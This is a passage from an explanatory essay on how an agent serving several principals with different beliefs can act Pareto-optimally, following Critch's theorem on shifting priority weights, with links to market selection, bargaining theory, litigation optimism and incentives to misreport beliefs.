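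If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Ann and Ben each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, although it leaves one of them with no cake.

In Critch's version, the principals disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the robot's sensors. The numbers are the same, because the robot can only settle bets on what it observes.

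Now suppose the robot looks at the cake first and then maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a fixed weight r on Ann's and 1 − r on Ben's. Giving Ann the whole cake scores 30r, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving Ben the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's color, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

| Ann's fixed weight | What the robot does | Ann gets | Ben gets |
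|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Ben the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Ann the cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Ben, so it could let the color decide. But no way of breaking the tie gives Ann more than 20. The same goes for Ben when Ann's weight is 2/3. Whatever the fixed weight, then, at least one of them would have been better off with the bet. (Both 2017 proofs contain a small slip at this point. They have Ann getting 20 when the robot always gives Ben the cake, whereas she gets 20 when it always halves it. The conclusion still holds.)

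### How strongly they have to disagree

The robot can carry out the bet if it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that this person gave to the color it sees. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights of Ann and Ben, and p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities they gave to red. When the cake is red, giving it all to Ann beats halving it if

30 w₁p₁ > 20 w₁p₁ + 20 w₂p₂, which simplifies to w₁p₁ > 2 w₂p₂.

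With equal weights, Ann gets the whole cake after red only if she thought red more than twice as likely as Ben did. She gave it 90 percent and he gave it 10, a ratio of nine, so she gets the cake. If they had given it 60 and 40 percent, the ratio would be 1.5 and the robot would halve the cake. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 each gets from half the cake. If each were two thirds sure of winning, the bet and the even split would be equally good.

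The factor of 2 arises because moving half a cake from Ben to Ann lowers his utility by 20 and raises hers by only 10. When people's utility is smooth, some small bet is worthwhile however slight their disagreement, but this robot can't make small bets because it can't cut thin slices.

### The proof

The proof starts by plotting each policy's expected utility for the two principals. The cake example has nine policies that don't randomize, because the robot has three options for each of the two colors. In each cell below, the first number is Ann's expected utility and the second is Ben's.

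| | Green: all to Ann | Green: half each | Green: all to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: all to Ann | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| Red: half each | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| Red: all to Ben | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

The robot may also pick a policy at random before it starts and then follow it throughout. Each principal's expected utility from such a mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the individual policies, weighted by the probability of picking each one. On a graph with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, the mixtures of two policies fill the straight line between those policies' points. The points for all policies, including mixtures, therefore form a *convex* region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

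Because the region has no dents, we can lay a ruler against its edge at any Pareto-optimal point so that the whole region lies on one side of the ruler. The slope of the ruler gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point maximizes

w₁ × Ann's expected utility + w₂ × Ben's expected utility.

With weights of 1 each, the bet scores 54 and no other policy scores more than 47. The bet remains the best policy as long as neither weight is more than 4.5 times the other. If Ann's weight is between 4.5 and 18 times Ben's, the best policy gives her the whole of a red cake and half of a green one. (Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive. With a weight of zero on Ben, the agent might pass up a chance to help him at no cost to Ann.)

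These weights are fixed too, but the robot applies them before anyone knows the cake's color. It compares whole policies, and each person's prior enters through that person's expected utility. The robot that failed applied its weights after it had seen the cake, when the probability each person had assigned to a red cake no longer mattered.

To turn this choice of a whole policy into an instruction for each moment, Critch imagines a coin flip before the agent starts. The coin selects Ann with probability w₁ or Ben with probability w₂, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The world then works the way the selected person believes, and the goal is to maximize that person's utility. The agent never sees the result. For any policy, the expected utility in this problem is w₁ times Ann's expected utility plus w₂ times Ben's, which is the sum from before. So the Pareto-optimal policies are the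 best policies for a single decision-maker who faces this problem.

A single decision-maker can plan one step at a time. By a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, the best action after a given history depends only on that history and on what may follow, and not on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. The agent also learns about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin selected Ann is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Ann's prior gave to the observations so far. After a history h, the agent should therefore choose the action a that maximizes

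w₁ P₁(h) E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ P₂(h) E₂[U₂ | h, a].

P₁(h) is the probability Ann assigned to everything the agent has observed, taking the agent's actions as given. She gets no credit for predicting the actions because she helped choose the policy. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility Ann would expect from action a after updating her beliefs on the same history. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Ben. The proof works the same way for any number of principals.

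### What the rule implies

The priority weights change in the same way as the Nash planner's did after a moisture reading:

Ann's weight now ÷ Ben's weight now = (w₁ ÷ w₂) × the Bayes factor for everything observed so far.

If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights become 90 and 10 percent. Giving Ann the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Ben scores 3. Ann and Ben wanted the same thing in the damp wall example, so the evidence changed only how much each person's beliefs counted. Here they each want the cake, so the wishes of the person who predicted better also count for more.

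The agent has to use each person's own beliefs to judge what that person will gain. Suppose the robot could spend an afternoon repairing Ben's old boat, which only Ben cares about. Ben is 80 percent sure that the repair will work, and Ann thinks the chance is 20 percent. The robot should use Ben's 80 percent, rather than Ann's estimate or its own, even if Ann has predicted everything else far better. Ben's poor record lowers the weight the robot gives his utility, but the robot still uses his beliefs to estimate what the repair is worth to him.

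If Ann and Ben share a prior, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal and drop out of the comparison. The agent then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's formula. The weights also stay fixed if the two disagree only about things the agent's observations can't reveal. For example, they might disagree about what happens after death and still give the same probability to everything a household robot will ever see.

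### Two ways to read the coin

One of Critch's two interpretations is that the agent settles bets between the principals. A policy is Pareto optimal when the agent can't settle any further bet that both principals would want to make.

He calls the other interpretation "moral realism". The coin would then stand for a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is the right one to pursue. A robot that saw a red cake would conclude that Ann's wishes were probably the right ones. Critch describes the coin as a fiction, and notes that many people would call it a mistake to mix facts and values like this. Ann and Ben can apply Bayes' rule to their beliefs alone and leave their utilities unchanged. But Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like this agent, a shift in the weights might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral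 question.

It is safer to treat the coin as only a device for calculation. A red cake is evidence about the color of cakes, and it gives nobody a reason to think Ann's wishes matter more. Her weight rises because she and Ben agreed beforehand to a policy that raises it when the cake is red.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the result descriptive rather than normative, partly because he thought the rule unfair to people who start with mistaken beliefs. He cared about Pareto optimality because it makes cooperation more likely. If a plan leaves out an improvement that would harm nobody, the plan is more likely to be worse for someone than walking away, and then there is no cooperation.

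### A cake every day

Over a long series of observations, the weights can move far. Suppose the robot receives a cake every day, and each cake's color is independent of the others. Ann is certain that 60 percent of the cakes will be red in the long run, and Ben is certain that 40 percent will be. They start with equal weights.

Each red cake multiplies Ann's weight relative to Ben's by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on how far one color leads the other. A lead of one gives 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2, so the robot halves the cake. A lead of two gives 2.25, which is above it. The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Ann whenever red leads by two or more, to Ben whenever green does, and half to each otherwise. Because Ann and Ben disagree too little to support a bet on a single cake, the second day is the first on which either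 can receive a whole one.

Now suppose that Ann is right. The logarithm of the ratio then grows each day by an average of

0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.081.

After 50 days with 30 red cakes and 20 green ones, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The counts depend on luck, though, and there is a 6 percent chance that green cakes outnumber red ones after 50 days.

| Day | Utility Ann and Ben each expect from that day's cake when they agree on the policy | Utility Ben gets on average if Ann is right |
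|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 27.9 | 2.5 |

Both of them agree to the arrangement because they expect it to get better every week, which is also why Ben will be so disappointed.

If neither of them is right, the drift favors whoever is closer to the truth, as measured by the standard *relative entropy*. If the true probabilities are q(s) and a person believes p(s), that person's relative entropy is the sum over all results s of q(s) × ln(q(s) ÷ p(s)). The logarithm of Ann's weight relative to Ben's grows on average by his relative entropy minus hers. If exactly half of the cakes are red in the long run, Ann and Ben are equally wrong and there is no drift, but the weights still wander. About a third of the time, one color leads by eight or more after 50 days, which puts one of them ahead by at least 26 to 1 through luck alone.

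### Why an open mind is cheaper

Ben loses so quickly because he is certain about the frequency and never learns. The theorem also allows a principal's prior to cover several possible frequencies, in which case the agent gives that principal credit for learning from the evidence. The table shows how far Ben falls behind Ann when she is certain that 60 percent of the cakes are red and exactly 60 percent are.

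| What Ben believes at the start | Ann's lead after 50 cakes | Ann's lead after 500 cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 40 percent red | 58 to 1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| Every frequency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely | 5.8 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| A 90 percent chance of 40 percent red and a 10 percent chance of 60 percent red | 8.7 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

In the last row, Ben soon learns that the frequency is 60 percent, and from then on he predicts as well as Ann. Her lead never exceeds 10 to 1, because he gave the true frequency a probability of one tenth at the start. In the middle row, Ben has to find the frequency among infinitely many possibilities. He keeps falling behind, but so slowly that it would take about 5,000 cakes for him to be as far behind as the stubborn Ben is after 50.

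If Ben gives an observation a probability of zero and it happens anyway, his weight drops to zero permanently. A principal who expects the agent to run for a long time therefore has a strong reason not to rule anything out.

### The same process in markets

Economists have long suspected that markets work this way. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money to traders with accurate ones, who then set the prices. This is closely connected to Critch's theorem, because in a complete market, where people can trade on every possible event, the outcome is Pareto optimal by the traders' own beliefs.

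With logarithmic utility, Ann and Ben's shares of their 3,300 dollars in savings are proportional to their weighted probabilities, so each trader's share of the wealth is that trader's priority weight. If they agree to divide the money according to the colors of the next 50 cakes, and 30 are red, Ann receives about 3,244 dollars and Ben about 56.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only a consumer's beliefs and discount factor (a measure of patience) determine whether they survive in the long run or end up with nothing. Other things being equal, the survivors are people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose priors include the truth, and among these, those with fewer possibilities to sort through have an advantage. This matches the last two rows of the table about Ben's beliefs. Beker (2016), in *The Market Selection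 Hypothesis*, teaches this result alongside a 2000 paper by Sandroni on whether markets favor people who can make accurate predictions.

A more patient principal can gain priority over one who predicts better. Suppose Ann values each day's cake 10 percent less than the previous day's, while Ben values them all equally. After 50 days, Ann's better predictions have multiplied her relative weight by 58, but her impatience has multiplied it by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Ben's weight is then about three times Ann's.

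Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, extended the theory to traders who use learning methods from computer science. They measure a trader's *regret*, which is how far the logarithmic growth of the trader's wealth falls short of that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. They found that a trader survives in a competitive market only if total regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. This is stricter than the usual standard in computer science, which requires only that average regret per period shrink to zero. A trader whose regret grows as slowly as the logarithm of time meets the usual standard but can still end up with nothing.

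They also found that Bayesian learning is fragile. If a Bayesian's prior excludes the true model, even by a small margin, any competitor with a no-regret method will eventually take all the wealth. Small random errors in updating have the same effect. For a changing world, they propose keeping the weight on each hypothesis from getting too close to zero, so that it can recover if the hypothesis becomes useful again. Critch's rule doesn't protect principals' weights in this way. If the cakes switched to 40 percent red after 50 days, Ben would need about another 50 days to catch up with Ann.

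The market selection hypothesis has well-known exceptions. Blume and Easley showed that it can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't trade on every event. They later added that the conditions for survival in the earlier papers are necessary but not sufficient. The hypothesis can also fail when lives are short. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), the people who set prices are rich because they were right in the past, while new people keep entering the market and those with accurate beliefs die before they can profit from them.

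An agent that can condition its actions on everything it observes resembles a complete market, so the first exception matters less for it. Time is a more serious limit. After ten cakes, Ann's typical lead is only 2.25 to 1, and there is still a 17 percent chance that green is ahead.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a standard grid environment for testing learning programs. They marked some squares as goals for the first principal and others as goals for the second. The first principal believes that the agent always moves where it tries to go, while the second believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on a neighboring square instead.

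To find the agent's policy, the researchers solved the invented problem with the coin. The agent can always see its position on the grid, so it is unsure only about which principal the coin selected. Its best move depends on its position and on the current probability that the coin selected each principal. That probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the researchers could not check every value. They used point-based value iteration, which calculates the value of acting at a sample of probabilities and uses the results to approximate the rest. Their sample had 331 points.

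In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards the second principal's goal in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes in a row multiplied it by about 6. At the ninth frame, the agent turned around and headed for the first principal's goal.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had given this failure a probability of zero, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to the second principal's goal.

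The researchers also tracked how much the losing principal would still expect from the agent, since a principal who expects nothing more may want to end the cooperation. At each point along the path, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs and averaged the rewards. On the firm ice, the second principal stayed optimistic until the agent turned at the ninth frame, and then expected much less. On the slippery ice, the first principal expected nothing more after one move.

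The runs confirm that the program does what the theorem requires, but they are a very small test. Reviewers for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, pointed out that the theorem is about partially observable problems, whereas the agent on the lake could always see where it was. One reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy in advance from two models it already has, rather than learning by trial and error. Another thought that real principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

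A deeper difficulty, raised in Filan's interview, is that the theorem treats the principals as perfect Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. People also change their minds by thinking, and Critch regarded this as a major shortcoming of the framework. Ben might realize, without observing anything new, that his reasons for expecting green cakes were poor, but the agent would go on using the prior he had stated at the start.

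### How new the result is, and what came after it

The mathematics is simple, as the three papers acknowledge, and economists already knew part of it. The condition for dividing savings between people with different beliefs goes back to Wilson's work on syndicates, and it multiplies each person's weight by that person's probability. Blume and Easley had studied what happens to such allocations over time. Critch and Russell cite neither line of work. They add a general proof for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, whose actions can affect what it sees next, and whose principals may care about entirely different things.

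In Filan's interview, three years after the first paper, Critch said that individual researchers had shown interest but no group had taken up the problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, places the theorem in a wider program on AI systems that serve several people or institutions. It separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. An AI system might first help the parties resolve their factual disputes through discussion. The theorem applies to the disputes that remain, when the parties need a plan they can all accept without first agreeing on the facts.

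Recent work on AI has paid more attention to differences in what people want than to differences in what they believe. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) objects that the usual methods of training language models on human preferences don't address differences in people's models of the world, and treat the resulting variety in their answers as noise or inconsistency. It doesn't propose a way for people with different models to bargain.

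*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines different probabilities, though the parties in its model are parts of one neural network rather than separate principals. It uses *logarithmic pooling*, which takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. With equal weights, Ann's 90 percent for a red cake and Ben's 10 percent become 50 percent. A robot that replaced both beliefs with this number would expect no gain from betting on the color, and would cut the cake in half.

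## Reaching the agreement and keeping it

Always giving Ann the cake is a Pareto-optimal policy, but Ben won't help buy a robot that follows it. The weight-shifting rule determines how the priority weights must change after each observation, but it works with any starting weights, so Ann and Ben have to agree on those. Later, when the evidence counts against one of them, that person has to keep to the agreement.

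### Choosing the starting weights

Nash's solution is one way to choose. Weerahandi and Zidek (1981), in *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, applied it to a group of statisticians who must make one decision although their priors and utilities differ. Each calculates their own expected gain over what they have now, and the group chooses the decision that maximizes the product of these gains. Doing nothing is always an option, so anyone can veto a decision they expect to leave them worse off.

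If Ann and Ben get nothing without the robot, the bet on the cake's color has the largest product. It is worth 27 to each, and equal weights lead to it. Now suppose a neighbor offers Ann another robot, which is worth 24 to her, while Ben still has nothing. The bet then gains her only 3, so its product is 3 × 27 = 81. Another policy gives Ann all of a red cake and half of a green one, and is worth 29 to her and 18 to Ben. Its product is larger, at (29 − 24) × 18 = 90, so Ann's outside option has improved her terms.

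The group can also raise each member's gain to a different power before multiplying. Weerahandi and Zidek suggest that a member who lacks confidence might accept a small exponent and insist on a large one for a colleague with more expertise. But nobody had given an exact method for choosing the exponents.

Some people object that Nash's solution ignores how the parties' gains compare in value. If two people divide 100 chips, and one can cash each chip for a dollar while the other gets 99 dollars per chip, the solution gives them 50 chips each. They would receive equal money if the first got 99 chips and the second got 1. But Weerahandi and Zidek (1983), in *Elements of Multi-Bayesian Decision Theory*, found that among the solutions they considered, only Nash's was also optimal under a test based on subsamples of the group.

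A contract that applies Nash's solution separately to each possible result can expose a party to avoidable risk, though it may seem simpler to write. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019) show this in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*. In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier will share a profit of 9, 12 or 15 million dollars, depending on whether each has old or new hardware. The supplier dislikes risk and the laptop maker doesn't mind it. Nash's solution gives the supplier a third of the profit, so a supplier with an old chip would get 3 or 4 million, and one with a new chip 4 or 5 million, with equal chances. A contract that pays 3.5 million for an old chip and 4.5 million for a new one would cost the laptop maker the same on average and spare the supplier the risk.

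When the parties have different priors, the same shortcut leaves out the bet they could make on their disagreement. Ann and Ben would divide their 3,300 dollars of savings evenly after either election result, because their forecasts no longer matter once the result is known. The product therefore has to be calculated from the gains each party expects when they sign.

de Clippel and colleagues also model the negotiation itself. Both parties propose a contract, and each then decides whether to insist on their own proposal or be willing to accept the other's. Insisting risks a breakdown. As this risk shrinks, and under fairly mild conditions, the only efficient agreements they can approach are those of a solution that Roger Myerson proposed in 1984, which in the laptop example is the contract paying 3.5 or 4.5 million. Their main analysis assumes a common prior, but they state that the results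 extend to different ones.

### Targets that need a lottery

With Ann's outside option at 24, a mixture gives a larger product of gains than either of the two cake policies. Suppose the robot draws lots before it starts, choosing the policy worth 29 to Ann and 18 to Ben with probability 3/4 and the original bet with probability 1/4. Ann then expects 28.5 and Ben 20.25. Their gains are 4.5 and 20.25, and the product is 91.1, the largest available.

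On a graph of the two expected utilities, this target lies partway along the straight edge between the two policies' points. With weights of 9 for Ann and 2 for Ben, every point on that edge has the same weighted sum. The original bet scores 9 × 27 + 2 × 27 = 297, the other policy scores 9 × 29 + 2 × 18 = 297, and every mixture of them also scores 297. A robot told to maximize the weighted sum will therefore choose a point on this edge, but not necessarily the target.

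This could ruin the agreement. If Ann's outside option were worth 28 and the weights were still 9 and 2, the robot might choose the original bet, and Ann would have done better not to agree. Critch lists both problems as gaps in the theory. He suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly to curve the edge, so that each pair of weights picks out one point. Ann and Ben could also write the odds of the lottery into the agreement.

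Lotteries matter when opinions are far apart. In another example from Weerahandi and Zidek, two statisticians must name one number as their joint estimate, and they gain only if it is almost exactly right. Each has a bell-shaped opinion with a standard deviation of 1. If the peaks are no more than 2 apart, Nash's solution is the midpoint. If they are further apart, the statisticians toss a coin between two numbers, one nearer to each peak. With peaks 4 apart, each thinks the midpoint is only 14 percent as likely to be right as their own best guess. A coin toss between their two best guesses gives each about 50 percent of the chance they see in their own guess, so both prefer it to the midpoint.

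### Why a lawsuit may not settle

Suppose a patient sues a doctor for 100,000 dollars. She gives herself a 70 percent chance of winning, the doctor gives her 40 percent, and a trial would cost each of them 10,000. She expects 70,000 − 10,000 = 60,000 from the trial and won't settle for less. The doctor expects to lose 40,000 + 10,000 = 50,000 and won't pay more. They go to court, although whoever wins, they will have 20,000 dollars less between them than if they had settled.

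The trial is a bet, with the same probabilities as Ann's ticket on the mayor. Patient and doctor together see a gain of 30,000 dollars in it and pay 20,000 to place it. In a review of research on such cases, Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives the general condition. If neither side minds risk, they can't settle when

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) ÷ J,

where p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's probabilities that the plaintiff wins, c₁ and c₂ are their costs, and J is the award. Here 0.3 is more than 0.2. Risk aversion makes a settlement easier to reach, because it lowers the value of going to court for both.

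A cheaper bet would suit them better. Suppose they agree to let a retired judge decide the case in one afternoon, at a cost of 2,000 dollars each, and neither thinks this changes the patient's chances. The patient now expects to gain 68,000 dollars instead of 60,000, and the doctor expects to lose 42,000 instead of 50,000. They have kept the bet and together saved 16,000 dollars in costs.

The size of the bet also depends on how the court decides. Suppose the patient is sure that the judge will find her case 60 percent convincing, and the doctor is sure it will be 40 percent. If the judge awards everything to the side with the better case, she expects 100,000 dollars and he expects to pay nothing. If the judge instead awards her a matching share of the 100,000, she expects 60,000 and he expects to pay 40,000, and the trial costs are just large enough for them to settle. Yildiz credits this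 point to Andreoni and Madoff, who found in theory and in experiments that winner-take-all rules magnify the effect of optimism.

Optimism doesn't fully explain why talks fail. Parties settle more often when they face final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, than when they face conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can choose any amount. Farber and Bazerman argued that optimism alone can't account for this difference.

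### Settlements that keep the trial

Litigants can also go to trial under a *high-low agreement*, which sets a minimum and a maximum for what the plaintiff will receive. Suppose a jury that finds for the patient would award 100,000 dollars on average but might award as much as 400,000. She and the doctor could agree that he will pay 95,000 if she wins and 5,000 if she loses, whatever amount the jury awards. Before costs, she expects 68,000 dollars from this instead of 70,000, and he expects to pay 41,000 instead of 40,000. Each accepts a slightly worse result on average to rule out the worst outcome, which is receiving nothing for her and paying 400,000 for him.

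The joint gain they see in the bet is now 0.3 × 90,000 = 27,000 dollars, which still covers the 20,000 in trial costs. If they narrowed the range to less than about 67,000 dollars, the gain would no longer cover those costs, and they would do better to settle for a fixed sum.

Prescott, Spier and Yoon's *Trial and Settlement* (2014) is the first systematic study of these agreements. In their model, a trial is costly and risky, and both litigants are optimistic. A high-low agreement protects them from extreme awards but lets them speculate on the verdict as much as they want. The researchers also examined claims data from a national insurance company to see which factors lead litigants to discuss or sign such agreements, and found patterns consistent with the model. These patterns are weaker support than direct measurements of beliefs would be, because litigants may have other motives. For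 instance, Prescott and colleagues consider whether the agreements help stop both sides from spending heavily on lawyers whose efforts cancel out.

Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, place high-low agreements on a continuum between a full trial and a full settlement. According to a review on Jotwell, litigants can cut the cost of a decision, reduce its risk or increase what they expect from it without ending the dispute. Their evidence includes a sample of New York's summary jury trials, a shortened form of trial. Litigants can't assume that every high-low agreement will hold up, since most jurisdictions have restrictions or guidance on such agreements and on when courts will enforce them (Civil Jury Project, *High Low Agreements*).

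### When optimism delays an agreement

Princeton University spent more than 40 million dollars on legal fees in a dispute with the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008. Economists since the 1930s have blamed such delays on optimism, arguing that if both sides expect to do well later, no offer can satisfy them both now. Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) that this argument often fails when the parties can keep talking for a long time.

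In his model, two people divide a dollar over several rounds. In each round, circumstances determine which of them makes an offer. If the other refuses, the dollar loses some value and a new round begins. They may disagree about who will make the offers. *Optimism* about a round is the sum of the probabilities they each give to making the offer themselves, minus 1. If Ann puts her chance at 80 percent and Ben puts his at 70 percent, optimism is 0.5.

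Suppose the dollar keeps only 60 percent of its value from one round to the next, and each bargainer is always certain of making every remaining offer. With two rounds, they can't agree in the first. Each expects to take everything in the second round, which is worth 60 cents now, so satisfying both would take 1.20 dollars. With four rounds, they agree immediately. The table runs backwards from the last round, and in each round 100 cents stands for whatever the dollar is still worth at that point.

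| Round | What each expects from waiting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | Whoever makes the offer takes everything |
| 3 | 60 cents | They can't agree |
| 2 | 36 cents | Whoever makes the offer keeps 64 cents |
| 1 | 38 cents | They agree |

In round 2, both know that talks in round 3 would fail, so refusing an offer means waiting two rounds. Each also demands at least 36 cents, which leaves only 28 cents to bargain over. The chance to make the offer in round 2 is therefore worth little, and neither side finds it worth waiting for in round 1.

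The general theorem extends this reasoning. Let δ be the fraction of the dollar's value that survives each round, y the optimism about the current round, and S the sum of what the two expect at the start of a round. They agree in the current round if δ × (next S) is no more than 1, and then

S = 1 + y × (1 − δ × next S).

The bracket is how much more the proposer can take than waiting is worth to them. If the next S is at least 1, the bracket is at most 1 − δ. Since y can't exceed 1, S is at most 2 − δ, which is never more than 1/δ. The principals would therefore have agreed one round earlier as well, and by the same argument in every round before that.

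The theorem requires that the bargainers' beliefs are common knowledge, that they don't revise them as they watch who makes the offers, and that neither becomes pessimistic until enough rounds have passed. The number of rounds depends on the cost of delay. If the dollar loses 1 percent of its value per round, they agree immediately provided that optimism will last for about 70 rounds. Yildiz concludes that a large amount of optimism isn't enough by itself to cause delay, though he doesn't deny that optimism can cause it.

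A nearby deadline is one thing that can delay agreement. Suppose there are only eleven rounds, the dollar loses 5 percent of its value in each, and each person is 90 percent sure of making any given offer. Both expect about 54 cents from waiting until the last round, so they wait, as everyone can foresee. Each would have expected 86 cents from a conditional agreement that gave everything to whoever got to make the offer in the second round. They want to bet on who will have the bargaining power, and waiting for the deadline is a very slow way to do it. Yıldız, in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, found that if the parties can reach every Pareto-optimal division throughout the talks, immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium outcome.

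Learning can also cause delay. Each side expects new evidence to prove it right, so it may wait for the other to change its mind. In Yildiz's 2004 model, beliefs change quickly at first and then more slowly, and the parties settle once further persuasion is no longer worth the wait. By then, they may have lost about 17 percent of what they had to divide.

The same thing can happen in a house sale. In a model by Thanassoulis that Yildiz describes, the seller is more confident than the buyer that a second buyer will turn up. Each week without one lowers the seller's confidence, and eventually they agree on a price. They may agree sooner if the seller is almost certain a second buyer will come, because such a seller learns so slowly that the buyer gives in.

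Yildiz also reports the most detailed evidence on learning, from Watanabe's study of medical malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999.

| Who is judging | Plaintiff's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs at the start | 96% |
| Defendants at the start | 30% |
| Estimated actual frequency | 50% |

Watanabe inferred these probabilities by fitting a model of optimism and learning to the records, not by asking the litigants, so their accuracy depends on the model. The model reproduces the delays fairly well, with a fitted average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement against an actual 7.4. If the litigants couldn't learn, they would go to trial with a gap of 66 percentage points unless their combined costs came to about two thirds of the award.

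The number of parties matters too. Three people who are each certain of making the next offer have an optimism of 2, while two people can't exceed 1. Ali (2006) showed that with three or more parties, constant optimism can cause periods when agreement is possible to alternate with periods when it isn't. According to Yildiz, the loss from these delays shrinks towards zero as the parties make offers more frequently.

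Finally, the theorem covers only optimism about a share in a future agreement. A party who plans to take an outside option, such as a patient who looks forward to a jury's award, doesn't need the other side's consent, so the other side's stubbornness doesn't lower that party's hopes.

### Reasons to misreport

These calculations assume that the parties know each other's beliefs, but either may gain by lying about their own. In the sale of the 100-dollar ticket, Nash's rule sets a price halfway between the two probabilities. If Ann pretends to give the mayor only a 50 percent chance, the price falls from 55 dollars to 45 and her expected gain rises from 15 to 25. Ben can gain in the same way by claiming 60 percent. If both lie, her stated value is below his and they don't trade.

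The best lie depends on the setting. Ann gets a better price for the ticket by seeming less confident than she is, whereas a party in Yildiz's model gets a larger share by seeming more confident about the future. Yildiz notes that if beliefs were private, people would try to build a reputation for optimism, which could bring back the delays that his theorem rules out.

Bargainers also have a reason to lie about their outside options. When two people divide ten dollars, one who falsely claims to have four dollars available elsewhere gets seven instead of five. If both claim six, they reach no agreement.

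Critch lists both kinds of lie as unsolved problems for a shared machine. Suppose the robot gives Ann and Ben equal weight and can spend an afternoon either repairing Ben's boat, which is worth 10 to him if the repair works, or doing a chore that is worth 9 to Ann. Ben thinks the repair has an 80 percent chance of working, so its expected value to him is 8. If he reports that truthfully, the robot does the chore. If he claims 95 percent, the expected value appears to be 9.5 and the robot repairs the boat.

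This lie is risky for Ben. If the repair fails, his weight falls relative to Ann's by a factor of 16, because he claimed that failure had a 5 percent chance and she gave it 80 percent. If he had told the truth, the factor would have been 4. A claim about something the robot will never observe carries no such risk, so the weight-shifting rule discourages only some exaggerations.

Critch also considers principals who have information they haven't shared. If Ben has had the attic surveyed, Ann may want to see the report before they choose a policy, and might accept a lower weight in return for it. He suggests that each principal could state their probability as a function of the other's, and then they could look for a pair of numbers that fits both statements. For example, if Ann will move halfway from 70 percent towards Ben's number, and Ben will move halfway from 40 percent towards hers, the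 only pair that fits is 60 percent for Ann and 50 percent for Ben. But several pairs may fit. If each promises to believe whatever the other believes, any pair of equal numbers fits.

### Bets that a party can influence

Often the parties disagree about something that no court or robot can check. Eliaz and Spiegler, in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, study parties in this position whose priors are also private. The hidden fact will affect a market price or what someone does later, so the parties can bet on that instead. But a party to the bet may be able to change the result.

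Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether Ben will still enjoy the cottage next summer. They can't verify his enjoyment, but they can bet on whether he spends July there. If he has come to hate the place, a month there would be as bad for him as losing 300 dollars. If he loves it, staying away would be only as bad as losing 50, because he also likes the beach.

If Ben is the one who expects to love it, he wins the bet by going, and the difference between winning and losing can be up to 300 dollars before he would go just for the money. If Ann is the one who expects him to love it, Ben wins by staying away, and a difference above 50 dollars would tempt him to stay away whatever he feels. The same amount of disagreement can therefore support a much larger bet in one direction than in the other. Because their priors are private, neither knows beforehand which direction they need.

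Eliaz and Spiegler find that, in general, the parties can carry out fewer of the efficient bets as the costs of manipulation differ more between states of the world or between the parties. The holders of the Genzyme rights faced the second problem, because Sanofi could affect whether Lemtrada met its targets and they could not.

### Holding the loser to the agreement

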